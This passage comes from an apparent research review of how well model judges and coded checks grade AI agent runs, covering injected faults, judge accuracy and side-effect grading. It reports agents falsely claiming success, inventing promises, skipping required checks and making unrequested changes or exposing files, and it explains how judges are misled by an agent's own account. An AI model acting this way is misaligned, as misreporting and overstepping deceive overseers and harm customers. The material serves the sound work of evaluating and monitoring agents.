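| None (clean runs) | Follows the procedure | Correct | No | 33% | 0% |

On the first four types, the reply-only judge's Δ is zero, as the argument implies. Its recall of 34% to 76% equals the rate at which it flags clean replies in the same situations. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent correctly escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer request. Skipped checks and wrong amounts occur only in refund cases, so the judge seems better at catching them.

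Comparing recall with the overall false-alarm rate would have hidden this. The judge flagged 74% of the skipped checks and 33% of all clean runs, which looks like substantial detection unless each faulty run is compared with its own parent. When Mohammadi reran the same prompt two months later, on a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the four types dropped to between 20% and 26%, and Δ was again zero.

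The full comparison has three more graders. One is a coded check with eight rules, one takes a majority vote over three answers from the step-checking judge, and one is a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the step-checking instructions.

| Grader | Recall, silent faults | Recall, loud faults | False alarms | Δ, all faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight coded rules | 43% | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |
| 14B, reply only | 45% | 84% | 33% | 0.16 |
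| 14B, checks each step | 77% | 98% | 0% | 0.83 |
| 14B, majority of three | 76% | 96% | 1% | 0.81 |
| 8B, checks each step | 98% | 100% | 100% | −0.01 |

(The Δ column covers 251 of the 300 faults, because the judges had not graded the parents of the rest.)

The 8B model has the highest recall in the table, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. The majority vote took three times as long as a single pass, with no measurable gain. The coded rules missed every wrong tool and every invented promise because none of the eight rules checks the order of the tools or the content of the reply.

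The reply-only judge's 84% recall on loud faults overstates its ability to catch serious failures, because 55 of its 105 flags on those faults were on runs that looked exactly like their clean parents. After pairing, its Δ is 0.39 on loud faults and 0.05 on silent ones. All of the 0.39 comes from early stops, where the holding message reveals the fault.

### Evidence that the judge has but does not use

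The two 14B judges differ in both what they see and what they are told to assess, so Mohammadi tested the combinations separately. A judge that saw every step but was told to assess only the reply reached a Δ of 0.69 on the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged, compared with 1.00 for the judge told to check each step. It still caught every skipped check and wrong amount, but only 32 of 50 invented arguments and 6 of 50 wrong tools. Telling a judge to check each step without showing it the steps left Δ at about zero. So the judge needed to see the steps for all four fault types, and the instruction to check them helped with two.

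Invented promises are a different kind of failure, because the step-checking judge had all the evidence it needed to catch them. It caught 9 of 50, for a Δ of 0.18, about the same as the reply-only judge's 0.16. In one run, the reply told the customer that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, though no subscription appeared in the trajectory. The judge checked the six steps, found them correct, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

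Even the 0.18 detection rate comes mostly from one invented promise. Mohammadi used four, and the judge caught the one about a €10 voucher all eight times but the other three only once in 42 attempts. In at least 11 of the 41 misses, the judge's explanation mentioned the invented content and accepted it. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts that had passed a faulty run in a medical setting. Similarly, in nine of them, the judge noted that a value in the agent's report contradicted the patient's record but passed the run anyway. Checking the reply separately against the tool results might help with invented promises, but Mohammadi did not test this.

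### Precision when 5% of runs are faulty

Three quarters of Mohammadi's test runs are faulty, which is far more than most services would see. He therefore recalculates precision for traffic in which 5% of runs are faulty:

precision = (0.05 × recall) / (0.05 × recall + 0.95 × false-alarm rate)

Out of 1,000 such runs, 50 are faulty and 950 are clean. The reply-only judge has an overall recall of 61%, so it flags about 31 of the faulty runs. It also flags 33% of the clean ones, or about 314. As a result, 9% of the runs it flags are faulty, compared with 5% of runs picked at random.

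The step-checking judge flags about 43 of the faulty runs. It raised no false alarms on the 100 clean runs in the test, which gives it a precision of 100%, but that is too few runs to rely on the figure. A judge with a true false-alarm rate of 3.6% would still have about a 1 in 40 chance of flagging none of them. At that rate it would flag about 34 of the 950 clean runs, and its precision would be about 55%. The majority vote raised one false alarm in 100 clean runs, which is enough to lower its precision to 82%.

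Both recall figures are also based on equal numbers of each of the six faults. If most real faults were invented promises, the step-checking judge would catch far fewer than 43.

### How far the argument reaches

The argument does not apply to a judge that can query the refund table or that receives its contents, because the second premise is then false. It also does not cover faults that change the reply, and how many real faults do so is an open question. Mohammadi's software kept the reply unchanged for 200 of his 300 faults. In 75 of those, the agent refunds the full order total while the reply still gives the correct lower amount. A real agent would probably have stated the amount it refunded. When Mohammadi had a model run the support desk, it did so in all 20 refund replies.

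In that small trial, Qwen2.5 14B handled 60 requests, and none of its replies matched the script's word for word. The coded rules and a check of the outcome found 13 faulty runs, all of which stopped early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, while the step-checking judge flagged 6. Seven of the faulty runs stopped after looking up the order and sent a reply that sounded like a resolution, and the step-checking judge passed all seven. But the reply-only judge also raised more false alarms, flagging 18 of the 47 runs that had passed the rules, compared with 4 for the step-checking judge. The trial doesn't establish which judge is better, because it had so few faulty runs and used one model as both agent and judge. It does show that the large advantage from seeing the steps depends on the kind of fault.

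The wording of a real reply can also indicate a fault indirectly. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) collected 616 false successes from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that includes a check of the final database. A simple classifier that counted words in the agents' closing messages separated false successes from real ones with an AUC of 0.83 on tasks not used in training. This result could be partly circular, because Advani had used certain phrases in the closing messages to identify the false successes. However, hiding the 30 most important words barely changed the result in a related test. These findings are consistent with the argument, because the messages did differ on average. But the classifier relied on the habits of particular agents, which a new agent may not share.

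Silent faults occur without anyone injecting them. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that agents broke procedural rules in 48 of 58 tau2-bench runs with perfect scores, although some of the rules were minor, such as a ban on sending text and a tool call in the same message.

Mohammadi's study is also limited to one environment and two small models. The zero holds for any model with the same restricted view, but the other figures might not. Ghafouri repeated the design with six openly available judges and 416 injected faults in MedAgentBench, the simulated health records that Kwok and colleagues also used. Ghafouri instructed the judges to check each step. Each row of the table adds one kind of evidence to the row above it.

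| What the judge sees | Δ, faults that leave the answer unchanged | Δ, faults that change the answer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Responses from the record system | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Seeing the record system's responses helps the judges a great deal, but seeing the agent's reasoning adds nothing overall. For misreported clinical values, the reasoning lowered Δ by 0.18, perhaps because it makes the false value look justified. The strongest of the six judges would have a precision of 63% if 5% of runs were faulty and 25% if 1% were.

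The argument doesn't account for the 0.00 in the first row. These faults changed the answer, so the argument doesn't rule out detecting them, but the judges still couldn't. An answer with the wrong potassium level looks as plausible as one with the right level unless the judge has the lab result to compare it with.

### When an answer is enough evidence

For a closed mathematics problem, the question and the model's answer can be enough to grade whether the answer is correct. If the task is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, the correct answer is 5,050 regardless of how the model reached its answer. A weak grader may get the sum wrong, but a better one can fix that without more evidence. Grading the reasoning as well requires reading it, since a wrong method can produce a right number.

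For other questions, the usual remedy is to give the judge a reference answer, which supplies the outside facts. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes this set-up as standard. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges tend to credit wrong answers when they have no reference, and when they have only references, they mark down correct answers that the references leave out.

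A correct answer can become wrong when the facts change. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this with questions about which document specified a given internet standard on a given date. An answer that cites the old document is correct before its replacement comes out and wrong afterwards. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, with any sentence announcing the replacement removed. When they also received a correct record of which documents were still in force, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations.

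Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. Each judge had caught more of these 24 errors with no record at all:

| Judge | Errors caught from the documents alone | With the incomplete record | With the same record labelled as an unverified note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 |
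| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 |

Labelling the record as unverified let three of the judges recover most of the catches they had lost, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 10 of 48 citations to documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced, but none when it treated the record as authoritative. An incomplete log of an agent's tool calls could mislead a judge in the same way, which is a good reason to distinguish an empty record from a missing one, as Drupal does.

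Judges also have trouble noticing what an answer leaves out, even when they have all the facts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a note summarizing it. They counted how often a judge scored a flawed note below its correct version, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight judge designs, judges did so 79% to 94% of the time when the flawed note had added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it had left something out.

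Listing the facts in the transcript first, then checking the note for each one, helped the judges detect omissions. Doing this in a single prompt caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. Using a separate check for each fact caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Rewording the prompt and taking votes did not make the judges usable for detecting omissions.

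## How accurately do model judges grade whole agent runs?

An agent's run can also leave out a required step. In one test, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart but stopped without buying it. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, passed the run, wrongly stating that the agent had purchased the cereal.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains this run and 1,301 others from web agents built on four models. Six experts graded the runs, marking each as a success or a failure and noting side effects and repeated actions. When a second expert regraded some of the runs, the two agreed 89.3% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded.

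Lù and colleagues then tested 12 model judges against the experts. GPT-4o had the highest precision. It received the agent's reasoning and actions and a text outline of the final page. Of the runs it passed, 69.8% had succeeded (precision), and it passed 83.1% of all successful runs (recall). The coded checks that came with the tasks had a higher precision, 83.8%, but a recall of only 55.9%. One check required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that named the park in a full sentence.

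These errors push the measured success rate in opposite directions. The experts found that an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 55.1% of tasks on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The measured rate was 64.1% with the GPT-4o judge and 30.8% with the coded checks.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tried to get better verdicts by choosing the judge's evidence more carefully. Their method, WebJudge, has three steps:

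1. A model lists the requirements in the task, such as a location and a minimum rating for a restaurant.
2. It describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and the method keeps only the relevant ones.
3. It gives a verdict based on the task, the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions.

WebJudge does not consider the agent's final response, because Xue and colleagues found that these responses often contained false statements. On 300 tasks attempted by six agents, WebJudge agreed with human graders on 85.7% of runs when it used OpenAI's o4-mini. Adding a small model trained to pick the screenshots raised this to 87.0%. Humans graded about 61% of the runs as failures, so a judge that failed every run would have agreed with them that often.

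WebJudge matched human graders more closely on overall success rates than on individual runs. For an agent named SeeAct, WebJudge reported a success rate of 30.0% and the human graders reported 30.7%, but they disagreed on about 44 of its 300 runs. WebJudge's wrong passes and wrong failures almost cancelled out, as they did in the invented refund table.

Xue and colleagues also ran WebJudge on the runs that Lù and colleagues had collected. With o4-mini, its precision was 82.0%, almost as high as that of the coded checks, but it was too strict in much the same way. It gave the Claude agent a success rate of 33.3% on WebArena, compared with the experts' 55.1%.

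### Twenty-seven judges and 1,019 runs

The models in both of those studies are now old. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges, including several released that year, on runs by agents that operate websites, Android phones, and Windows and Ubuntu computers. The agents used models from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families, and some runs lasted 100 steps.

Three people graded each run independently after reading all of the agent's reasoning and actions and looking at every screenshot. All three agreed on 75% of the runs, and senior reviewers settled the rest. After the reviewers discarded runs with other problems, 1,019 remained, with 440 successes and 579 failures. The graders were deliberately strict. If a task asked for a fact and the agent supplied it from memory without checking it, the run failed even if the fact was correct.

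Each judge received the task, the last five screenshots, and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. It had no tools.

Sun and colleagues also made a hard set of 284 runs, mostly ones on which the human graders had initially disagreed. Senior reviewers rechecked each run, and 198 were failures. The table compares six of the judges with one that always answers "fail".

| Judge | Accuracy, all runs | Successes passed | Failures caught | Accuracy, hard set | Successes passed, hard set | Failures caught, hard set |
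|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 59.2% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 39.4% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 31.1% | 98.8% | 1.5% |
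| Always "fail" | 56.8% | 0% | 100% | 69.7% | 0% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge on both sets, but on the hard set it only matched the accuracy of the judge that always answers "fail". It did better than guessing there, passing about 70% of the successful runs and catching about 70% of the failed ones, but its passes were unreliable. It passed about 60 successful runs and about 60 failed ones, so only half of its passes were right, compared with about 86% on the full set.

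The average judge scored 52% on the hard set. The hard-set figures show how judges do on runs that people also found difficult to grade. They don't estimate accuracy in ordinary use, because Sun and colleagues picked these runs for their difficulty and included a large share of failures. Newer models may do better. The study did not include Claude Opus 5.5, the best judge in Subramanian's comparison.

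Wrong passes outnumbered wrong failures three to one across all 27 judges, and about two to one among the strongest. The most common mistake was passing a run that stopped before the task was complete, as in the cereal example, which made up two-thirds of all errors. Sun and colleagues describe this as the leading error of every judge, but their figures for GPT-5.2 don't fit that description. It wrongly failed about 119 successful runs and wrongly passed about 45 failed ones.

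Many of the hard failures were false successes. In one, the agent had to run `git status`, a command that lists changes to a code project. The command never appeared in the terminal, but the agent's account read as if the work were complete. In another, the agent entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file, but the formula returned zero even though the numbers it was supposed to use were visibly not zero.

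### Why judges pass failed runs

To find out what the judges relied on, Sun and colleagues changed one part of the evidence at a time and counted how many verdicts changed. They also had some judges grade the same evidence again, with some randomness in the output, to see how much verdicts vary when the evidence stays the same.

| Change | Verdicts that changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
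| Remove the agent's reasoning and actions | 22.7% | −7.2 points |
| Remove only the reasoning | 11.6% | −1.8 points |
| Show a different selection of screenshots | 5–7% | Less than half a point |
| Ask again with the same evidence | 6–9% | Little change |

Changing the screenshots changed the verdicts no more than asking the judge again did, but removing the text changed more than a fifth of them. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely much more on the agent's own account than on the screen. This would explain the false successes, because such a judge will tend to accept a false claim of success.

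The comparison somewhat understates the value of screenshots, though, because Sun and colleagues removed all the text but only swapped some screenshots for others or changed how many they showed. The judge could always see the final screen. Lù and colleagues ran a fairer test, in which a judge using GPT-4o mini received no view of the final page. Its precision was 60.7%, compared with 64.5% with a screenshot, and its recall was 73.9%, compared with 78.3%. Both figures fell by only about four points, so most of that judge's accuracy seems to have come from the agent's text.

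It is often reasonable for a judge to rely on the text, because the text includes the agent's actions. A search term the agent typed ten steps ago may be essential to the verdict but appear in none of the last five screenshots. The table also allows a rough estimate of how often the text helps. Each changed verdict either introduces an error or corrects one. If 22.7% of verdicts changed and accuracy fell by 7.2 points, then removing all the text introduced errors in about 15% of runs and corrected errors in about 8%.

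By the same calculation, the agent's reasoning alone introduced new errors in about 7% of runs and corrected existing ones in about 5%, though some of these changes are probably random. This is broadly consistent with Ghafouri's finding that showing judges the agent's reasoning added nothing overall.

Lù and colleagues describe a run in which the agent's reasoning misled the judge. A user asked the agent to filter a search by a particular ID. The agent tried several times and failed, but then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run.

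A warning in the prompt does not seem to be enough to stop judges from believing an agent's false claims of success. Sun and colleagues told every judge that the action history might contain such claims and that the agent's listed actions might not have worked. They suggest that explicitly asking the judge to verify completion could help more, but they did not test this. Xue and colleagues take a more direct approach and withhold the agent's final response from the judge. The judge may still see false claims from earlier in the run unless the agent's reasoning is also withheld, as it is in WebJudge.

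### More reasoning, more samples and more judges

Longer reasoning helped weak judges more than strong ones. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, but by only 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to its highest setting increased its accuracy from 89.0% to 90.4%.

Asking the same judge to grade the same runs again changed 6–9% of its verdicts, but its overall accuracy stayed about the same. These changes mostly average out in a success rate over many runs, but they make a single verdict, such as one on a customer's refund, less reliable.

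A majority vote among the top three judges scored only about one point higher than the best single judge and cost several times as much. Voting works best when judges make different mistakes, but the strong judges tended to fail on the same runs. Pairs of top judges agreed with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.71. Judges from the same model family agreed only slightly more than judges from different families, so using judges from three companies will not provide three independent opinions.

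Sun and colleagues also report that, on 99% of runs, at least one judge in the pool gave the correct verdict. They take this as a sign that a better way of combining verdicts could help. The figure is limited evidence for that because there are only two possible verdicts. If one judge passed every run and another failed every run, at least one of them would always be correct.

Training a judge for the job made a bigger difference. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on about 97,000 graded examples, then gave it a shorter round of training focused on false successes. Its accuracy on the full set rose from 76.7% to 86.1%. The share of failures it caught rose from 59.9% to 86.0%, but the share of successes it passed fell from 98.9% to 86.6%. Judging the full set once cost $1.36 with this model and about $86 with Claude Opus 4.8.

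The trained judge still scored only 60.2% on the hard set. Its training labels came from other model judges, and Sun and colleagues kept only the runs on which strong judges almost all agreed. This removes many doubtful labels, but not errors that all the strong judges make, such as grading a failed run as a success, and the trained judge will learn those errors.

### Grading how well the agent did

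The human graders also rated the 440 successful runs on *efficiency*, meaning how few steps the agent wasted, and *alignment*, which here means whether its actions stayed within what the task required. Sun and colleagues asked the model judges for the same ratings and scored each judge by its average recall across the rating levels, so a judge that gives every run the same rating gets 50%.

GPT-5.5 was the best judge on the efficiency and alignment ratings combined, averaging 63.5%. It scored 68.2% on efficiency but only 58.7% on alignment, where judges tended to give the top rating almost regardless of what the agent had done. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge of success, scored 52.9% on alignment, barely better than giving every run the same rating. A judge that can tell which agents complete tasks may therefore not be able to tell which ones work more carefully.

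Most judges were somewhat better at ranking runs by quality than at assigning the right rating, as the earlier comparison of ranking with pass/fail verdicts suggested. The ranking was still weak, and GPT-5.5's AUC was 0.667.

### Research agents with one fault inserted

Research agents search the web over many steps and write a long report. Often there is no single correct report to compare it with, and people may disagree about which of two reports is better. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) avoid these problems in *Time to REFLECT* by using pairs of runs, as Mohammadi does. They check that a run does not already contain a particular fault and have a language model insert that fault at one step or in one passage of the report. Two people then check each pair.

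Fourteen judges graded the two versions separately. A judge was correct only if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

| Where the fault is | Pairs | Best judge | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning | 140 | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| The agent's use of tools | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| The final report | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

These scores are low, but a score below 50% doesn't mean that a judge did worse than chance, because ties count as misses. A judge that always gives both versions the same grade scores zero. This probably happened to Qwen3-32B, which scored 0.0% on reasoning faults, since preferring the faulty version in all 140 pairs would be very strange. As with the printed grades that Kwok and colleagues tried to improve on, some of the judges' apparent failure to notice faults may come from scores that are too coarse.

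The judges did much better when they graded a single step or passage instead of the whole run or report. On reasoning faults, GPT-5.4 rose from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.1% to 55.4%. Even Qwen3-32B reached 21.4%. A small fault has less influence on the score when it is one sentence in a long record. But some faults, such as shallow reflection by the agent or a report that drifted off topic, were easier to see in the whole run.

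Rubrics had mixed effects. Scoring reports on separate dimensions, such as relevance and factual accuracy, helped every judge that *Time to REFLECT* tested with and without a rubric. When Gemini 3.1 Pro graded one passage at a time, adding a rubric raised its accuracy from 23.2% to 56.9%. But rubrics sometimes made judges, especially weak ones, worse at grading the steps of a run. That task required judges to follow a long record and keep several scores consistent at once.

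Judges were also less accurate at picking the original from a group that contained four to seven faulty versions. This is partly because the original has to beat all of them rather than one. But a system that chooses the best of several attempts also has to compare several candidates, so accuracy on pairs will overstate its judge's performance.

### Learning a rubric from true outcomes

Another possible remedy for judges that pass too many failed runs, which Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) call over-crediting, is to change the judges' instructions. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, they have software write the rubric. They start with runs whose true outcomes they know from checking the environment. A judge grades these runs, and a language model revises the rubric based on the judge's mistakes. The method keeps the revisions that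 bring the verdicts closer to the true outcomes. It then uses the final rubric, unchanged, on new tasks where the judge has no access to the environment.

The judge never changes, so the method needs no model training. A person can also read the finished rubric and correct it. Quinn and colleagues tested the method with one 7-billion-parameter model as both agent and judge. On τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, the judge wrongly passed 17.3% of failed runs with a general rubric and 11.5% with the learned one.

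The percentages correspond to nine and six wrong passes among the 52 failed runs in the test, a reduction of a third. Quinn and colleagues report that the improvement in overall agreement was not statistically significant (p = 0.248). The reduction in wrong passes is no better established, because it rests on only three runs.

On WebShop, a simulated shopping site where a purchase can be partly right, the learned rubric ranked runs slightly better than the general rubric. Its rank correlation with the true scores was 0.410, compared with 0.370 for the general rubric. But the general rubric's scores were slightly closer to the true ones. Using a learned rubric seems sensible, and it should be tested with a stronger judge and many more runs.

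Quinn and colleagues argue that a wrong pass matters more than a wrong failure, because a wrong pass can put a broken agent into service while a wrong failure only leads to a retry. This is reasonable for a team testing agents in a simulation. It is less convincing in the broken lamp case, because retrying a correct refund could pay the customer twice.

### Which biases carry over from grading answers?

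Researchers had documented several biases in model judges before such judges were widely used on agents. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) lists position bias (preferring an answer because of where it appears), length bias (preferring the longer answer) and self-preference (preferring answers from the judge's own model family). KC also measured the first two on text answers in four languages, using one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. When KC swapped the order of two answers, the judge kept the same preference in only 63% of English cases and 48% of Swahili cases. When KC padded answers with repeated sentences to test for length bias, the judge preferred the padded answer in 3 of 40 English comparisons and 10 of 40 Hindi ones. These samples are small, with ten original answers per language.

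Position bias can also affect a judge that compares two runs, so Kwok and colleagues vary the order of the runs, as do Wang, He and colleagues. The bias can't affect a judge that passes or fails a single run, because there is no second run to favor.

Length is more complicated. Xue and colleagues found that three of their agents took almost twice as many steps on failed tasks as on successful ones, often because they repeated actions or met unexpected pop-ups. Preferring longer runs would therefore often mean preferring failures. Sun and colleagues did find that judges were less reliable on long runs. On OSWorld, the test suite for desktop agents, accuracy against the coded checks fell from 76% to 57% when runs went past 16 steps, and the rate of wrong passes rose from 20% to 37%. This need not be a preference for length. The judges saw only the last five screenshots, which leave out more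 of a long run than of a short one. (The coded checks can also be wrong, so some of these "errors" may be correct verdicts.)

Whether self-preference carries over to grading agent runs probably depends on what the judge sees. Xue and colleagues argue that it should matter less for WebJudge, which mostly examines screenshots of websites that no language model wrote. That argument doesn't apply to a judge that reads the agent's reasoning, as the judges in *OSReward* did. A Claude judge could recognize Claude's style in that reasoning as easily as in an essay. Neither group tested for self-preference directly.

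Judges believing a false account of the agent's actions is partly an old problem. Judges of answers also tend to reward fluent, confident writing, and Quinn and colleagues trace over-crediting to this habit. But while a confident sentence in an answer is part of the work being graded, one in a run can describe work that never happened, even when the rest of the record contradicts it.

KC names two more biases specific to trajectories. *Argument blindness* means overlooking a wrong value that the agent passed to a tool, such as $95 instead of $40. *Hallucination blindness* means overlooking a call to a tool that doesn't exist. KC's software can damage a trajectory in nine ways to test for such biases, including adding useless steps to test for length bias. However, KC reports no results for trajectories.

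Mohammadi's experiment offers some evidence on the cause of argument blindness. The judge that received every step missed invented arguments only when it was instructed to assess the reply, so at least for that judge, the blindness came from the instructions rather than an inability to recognize a wrong argument.

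## How are side effects graded?

An agent that refunds $95 instead of $40 for the broken lamp has done the requested job badly. Another agent might refund the correct $40 and then cancel the rest of the order, which nobody asked for. The cancellation is a *side effect*, and a grader that only checks for the $40 will miss it.

Side effects are barely a problem with answers, because the grader can read an irrelevant paragraph and the user can skip it. An agent's unrequested change may be in a database table that neither the request nor the reply mentions. It may also be irreversible, as when a cancelled item sells out or an email has been sent. To recognize such a change, the grader needs a *baseline*, a standard for what should have stayed the same. In September 2026, UK AISI reported finding unrequested, out-of-scope actions in simulated tasks.

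### Comparing the shop before and after

Suppose the other $55 of the customer's order is a rug that the shop hasn't sent yet. The agent verifies the customer, refunds $40 and says so. The grader then compares a copy of the shop's database from before the run with one from after it:

| Record | Before | After | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds on this order | None | One, for $40 | Required |
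| Status of the lamp | Delivered | Refunded | Required |
| Support ticket | Open | Closed | Permitted |
| Date of last contact | 3 March | 9 March | Permitted |
| Status of the rug | Waiting to ship | Cancelled | Unexplained |

Let D be the set of changes the grader finds, R the required changes and P the permitted ones. The grader calculates two more sets, where "\" means "without":

missing = R \ D

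unexplained = D \ (R ∪ P)

The run passes if both sets are empty. Here nothing is missing, but the cancelled rug is unexplained, so the run fails even though the refund is correct.

An unexplained change isn't always a mistake. Halfway through the conversation, the customer may have asked the agent to cancel the rug, a request the task's author didn't foresee. In a live shop, other customers also change rows while the agent works, so this comparison is much easier in an isolated copy.

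Comparing two snapshots also misses some side effects. The agent might cancel the rug and restore it after the shop has emailed the customer about the cancellation. Reading private data doesn't change the files either. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a collection of harmful behavior that researchers elicited from coding agents, includes a case in which an agent searched outside the permitted folders and exposed an unrelated file. The grader also needs the record of the run to catch these effects.

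### What should have stayed the same?

The simplest method uses the state before the run as the baseline and treats every change from it as possible damage. It needs exceptions, because issuing the refund and closing the ticket are both changes. An email agent that replies to a message will also usually mark it as read, which few people would call damage.

A second option is to compare the final state with the result of a reference solution. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) does this for simulated customer service. Each task has one annotated outcome, and the final database must match it exactly. Some tasks also require the agent's replies to contain certain strings. Exact matching is a strict test because any side effect on the database, such as a cancelled rug order, would make the two databases differ. The method is still in use, for example in UI-TAU Bench (*When Interfaces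 Speak*, 2026).

Grading by exact match can fail an acceptable outcome, because a task may have more than one. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a τ-bench task in which a customer wants to cancel a basic economy flight because of a family emergency, which the airline's policy doesn't allow. The agent correctly refused to cancel the flight, change its date or add insurance, and then offered a new booking for $186, which the customer accepted. The policy allows new bookings, but the reference outcome contains no changes, so the run would have failed if the agent had made the booking. It passed only because the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message that accepted the offer, before the agent could book anything.

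AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use everyday apps, doesn't require an identical database. According to *ProST* (2025), it simulates nine apps, including Gmail and Venmo, with 101 database tables and about 100 users. Each task has hand-written assertions about the final database, and all of them must hold. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, note that these tests accept alternative solutions and still detect collateral changes. In the lamp example, one assertion could require a single $40 refund to any of the customer's payment methods, and another could require every other item in the order to stay the same. Whoever writes the assertions still has to decide which differences are acceptable, and an assertion that is too loose will miss a side effect.

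A third baseline is an explicit list of allowed changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of email, calendar and ticket tasks that each come with such a list. Code extracts every successful change from the record of the run and describes it by its tool, action, target and fields, and by whether anyone outside the workspace could see it. Any change not on the list counts as a violation, except marking a message as read while handling it. Separately, the code replays the changes on the starting state to check whether the agent met the goal, and neither check uses a model judge.

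In one SABench task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's urgent complaint about a technical fault. The list allows only one reply. Four of the 11 models tested also commented on an internal ticket about the same fault, which counts as a violation. A careful human assistant might have done the same, so the list may be too strict here.

Some benchmarks list what must not happen. *ToolSandbox* (2024) annotates its scenarios with milestones the agent should reach and "minefields" it should avoid. The agent can solve the task in its own way, but this method catches only the side effects that the annotator thought of, so cancelling the rug goes undetected if nobody listed it.

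Another approach measures the consequences. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after a user wrongly accuses them of a mistake. It replays a fixed series of later events on the final state and defines harm as the share of those events that fail. This separates damage that disrupts later work from harmless clutter, but misses harmful changes that none of the chosen events depends on.

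### Side effects in successful runs

SABench tested 11 models once on each of 201 tasks, for a total of 2,211 runs. Agents made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the task's goal.

The second figure is easy to misread because 45 of the tasks set no goal, so every run on them counts as successful. The requests in these tasks are ambiguous, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two emails fit that description. The agent should ask before changing anything, so these tasks authorize no changes. They account for 192 of the 252 "successful" runs with an unauthorized change. On the other 156 tasks, 60 of the 1,477 successful runs (4.1%) included an unauthorized change.

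In 39% of runs on ambiguous tasks, agents changed something without asking. This is a real fault, because every model had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous.

An agent's success rate is also a poor guide to how many side effects it causes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both met the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. The tasks contain deliberate traps, such as linked tickets and similar-looking emails, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary office work.

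The side-effect rate also depends on which changes are counted. Excluding extra operations on things the agent was already allowed to change lowers the overall rate from 15.2% to 13.3%. Counting only changes that people outside the workspace could see lowers it to 7.6%. The ranking of the models stays fairly similar under both rules.

To check the lists, three people judged 106 possible changes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. In the other six, the benchmark had flagged a change that the majority considered authorized, so the lists seem to err on the strict side. The remaining 28 changes had no clear majority, and a better grader can't resolve these cases because people disagree about what was authorized.

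### A correct end state can hide a broken procedure

A run can break the rules and still pass even a perfect comparison of final states. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could issue a product return without the user's confirmation and still score as a success. This is a silent fault, like the skipped identity check.

Cao and colleagues looked for such faults in τ-bench runs by three models. A judge using GPT-5 read each transcript together with the policy and the task's reference information. For a run to still count as a success, the agent also had to follow the policy, describe it correctly, do what it claimed to do, report data accurately, respect the user's wishes, and answer the user's questions.

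| Agent | Retail, τ-bench success | Retail, all requirements met | Airline, τ-bench success | Airline, all requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

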